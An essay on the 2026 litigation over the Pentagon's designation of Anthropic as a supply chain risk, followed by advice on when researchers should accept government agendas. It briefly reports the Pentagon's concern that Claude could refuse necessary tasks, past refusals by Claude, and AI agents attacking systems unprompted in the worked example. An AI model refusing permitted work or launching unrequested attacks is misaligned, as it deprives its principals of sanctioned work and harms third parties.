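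| **Main ruling** | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system. The government's case relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. By August the government had backed away from the claim that the company could access deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

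Michael's emails weakened his case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not use national security as an excuse to punish a critic.

The judges in Washington were interpreting a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports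 that the judges accepted that the company meant well but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her point is strong because Anthropic had written its limits into the contract rather than hiding them, as a saboteur would hide a weakness.

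The majority's reasoning could also apply very broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges at the May hearing suggested that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier were enough to justify the designation. Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, so in practice the label could depend on whom officials trust.

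The Pentagon needed to win only one of the cases to keep Claude out of its supply chain. It can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the September ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude. In the San Francisco case, government lawyers had already given up part of Hegseth's broader ban by stating that military contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*.

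On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The outcome seems less certain than Morse suggests, because three reversals don't show how often the court refuses to rehear cases.

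### Should elected officials decide every lawful use?

Hegseth's public argument was about democracy. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Such uncertainty matters because a commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will work.

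Thayer also accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. If so, the democratic argument supports ending Anthropic's contract, but not banning all military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Like Amodei, the managers of other suppliers are unelected, and they often decide what to sell and on what terms.

The veto argument depends on how many alternatives the Pentagon has. If four companies offer similar models, one company's refusal inconveniences the military for a few months. If only one company can do the job, or if all four refuse together, private executives could block a policy that Congress and the president both support. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Anthropic's veto was therefore weak, although Hegseth also praised Claude's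 "exquisite capabilities", and replacing Claude would have taken some time.

"Lawful" is also a weaker standard than it sounds when a technology is new. If Congress has never considered a kind of surveillance, its legality may reflect an old statute more than any democratic choice. Congress could write the two limits into law or explicitly reject them, and either would give the Pentagon a better answer to Anthropic than a designation does.

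Michael still defends the designation. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic bars using its software to manage battles or develop weapons. Those restrictions are much broader than the two the San Francisco court described, and the court said Anthropic had agreed to drop most of the others.

### What the refusal gained and cost

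Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. The company still survived and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its refusal also led to a court ruling that protects public criticism by government contractors.

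The refusal's effect on the Pentagon is less clear. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Other developers can supply models without the two limits, so the refusal may not have prevented any surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the dispute also warned the rest of the industry how the administration treats companies that won't do what it wants. Few academics could afford two federal lawsuits, and few have customers whose payments could replace a lost grant, so for most of them refusing alone is mainly a matter of conscience.

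Refusing as a group can be different from refusing alone. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) models scientists who stop reviewing grant applications because they think politics has taken over the funding. In the model, each refusal hurts the scientist's career, but the benefit of refusing grows as more colleagues join.

In a simplified version of Ray's model, each scientist who refuses to review loses 3 points and gains 10 times the share of scientists who refuse. If 20% refuse, each gains only 2, so the protest shrinks. If 40% refuse, each gains 4, so it spreads. The turning point is 30%. In the fuller model, political interference lowers the turning point and better pay for reviewers raises it, but the public may see an emergency pay rise as a bribe. The funding agency may also replace the missing reviewers with AI,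 which keeps applications moving but loses the public's trust. Ray did not fit the model to data, so it illustrates how a boycott might spread but can't predict whether one would.

### The case for following the official agenda

Access is the most concrete benefit of working with a government. AISI's staff could test Mythos Preview while most academics could only read about it. But access can disappear, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. A researcher who depends on it also has a reason to avoid criticizing whoever grants it. Keeping at least one line of research that needs only public models is a sensible precaution.

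Influence is harder to measure. An official is more likely to phone a researcher she already knows, and after an accident she may have only a few hours to choose one. But advisers easily overestimate their influence, because officials thank them even for advice that they don't follow. The best check is whether an adviser can name a decision that changed and explain what would have happened otherwise. An adviser who can't do that after several years may mostly be adding to the government's credibility.

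The best moral argument for following the agenda is that it has democratic authority. Taxpayers fund the research, so their representatives should have a large say in what it is for. A researcher who takes money to study fraud and secretly spends it on machine consciousness is cheating them, however important machine consciousness may be. But the government's authority doesn't extend to what the results show, or to research that others fund. Ministers can also disagree with the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for safety among Americans and Britons, so a safety researcher who ignores a pro-growth agenda may be closer to public opinion than the minister is.

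### The case for departing from it

Researchers worry most about losing their independence. A funder might suppress a paper, and people who expect to reapply for a grant may avoid awkward questions without anyone asking them to. But the alternative to government money is often company money, and an academic who relies on a developer for computing isn't obviously freer than one with a public grant and a written right to publish. Researchers should compare the funders actually available to them, as Demsetz recommended for institutions.

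An official agenda also leaves things out. The organisers of Asilomar excluded biological weapons, and AISI doesn't work on bias. Every agenda has to be narrow to be useful, and researchers have their own reasons to call a subject neglected, such as having spent years studying it. Their case for a subject is more convincing when they can name the harm, explain why the official work won't reduce it, and show that few other people are working on it.

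Agendas also change faster than research careers. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2023 to work with the US AI Safety Institute would, within two years, have seen a new president revoke the order behind its programme and his administration rename the institute. But some changes are improvements, such as the new attention to hacking after Mythos Preview, and companies can drop a research programme even faster than governments can. The risk that an agenda will change is therefore a better reason to choose durable projects than to avoid governments.

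### Four questions before saying yes

Officials can reasonably ask researchers to delay publication briefly while developers repair a dangerous flaw, or to leave out instructions that would help an attacker. They should not have a general right to block publication, because they could use it to hide findings that embarrass them. Some classified work is still worth doing, but researchers who do it should expect to influence only the people cleared to read it.

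Researchers should consider whether their work will keep its value after a change of government. Open software, measurements and trained people usually remain useful after an election, but a report written to support one minister's bill may not. If most of a project would become worthless once its funder lost interest, researchers should treat it as consultancy and charge accordingly.

An official question is narrow if an honest answer would be useful but incomplete, and wrong if any answer would mislead. "How well does this model hack when told to?" is narrow. "Which safety test can every American model pass?" is wrong, because it fixes the result before anyone has run the test. Researchers can work on a narrow question and state its limits. They should try to change a wrong question, and decline to work on it if they can't.

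Researchers considering a move to a crowded official subject can ask who else would do the work they leave behind. Little is lost if many others remain on their old subject, but a great deal is lost if only a few people work on it.

Researchers should usually turn down an offer if they would not be allowed to publish or if the research question is wrong. If they doubt the work's lasting value or worry that other work would be neglected, they should more often renegotiate the offer's size and terms than refuse it.

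### A worked example

Suppose a university group of six studies whether AI agents attack other systems without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A security agency offers the group £1 million over two years to measure how well new models hack when told to. About 200 researchers already work on that, but only 12 worldwide, including these six, study unprompted attacks.

The draft contract lets the agency read each paper 60 days before publication and remove details of unrepaired flaws, which is acceptable. It also lets the agency stop any paper that "may harm government interests". That could cover almost anything, so the group asks the agency to remove that clause and is prepared to turn down the contract if it stays.

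About two-thirds of the money would pay for simulated company networks and software that records what agents do on them. Both would be just as useful for studying unprompted attacks, so most of the work would keep its value if a new minister lost interest in hacking. The group should insist on owning the software or releasing it openly.

The agency's question is narrow. A low score would be reassuring about criminals' use of the model, but it wouldn't show that the model is safe to run unsupervised. The group can accept the question if it states this limit in each report.

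The main obstacle is the number of people working on each subject. If all six moved, they would increase the number of hacking researchers by 3% and halve the number studying unprompted attacks. But £1 million can pay for three new researchers for two years at £150,000 each a year, leaving £100,000 for computing. The group should therefore offer to hire three people for the agency's project and keep its existing members on their own work, apart from some time spent supervising. If the agency insists on the original six, the group should decline.
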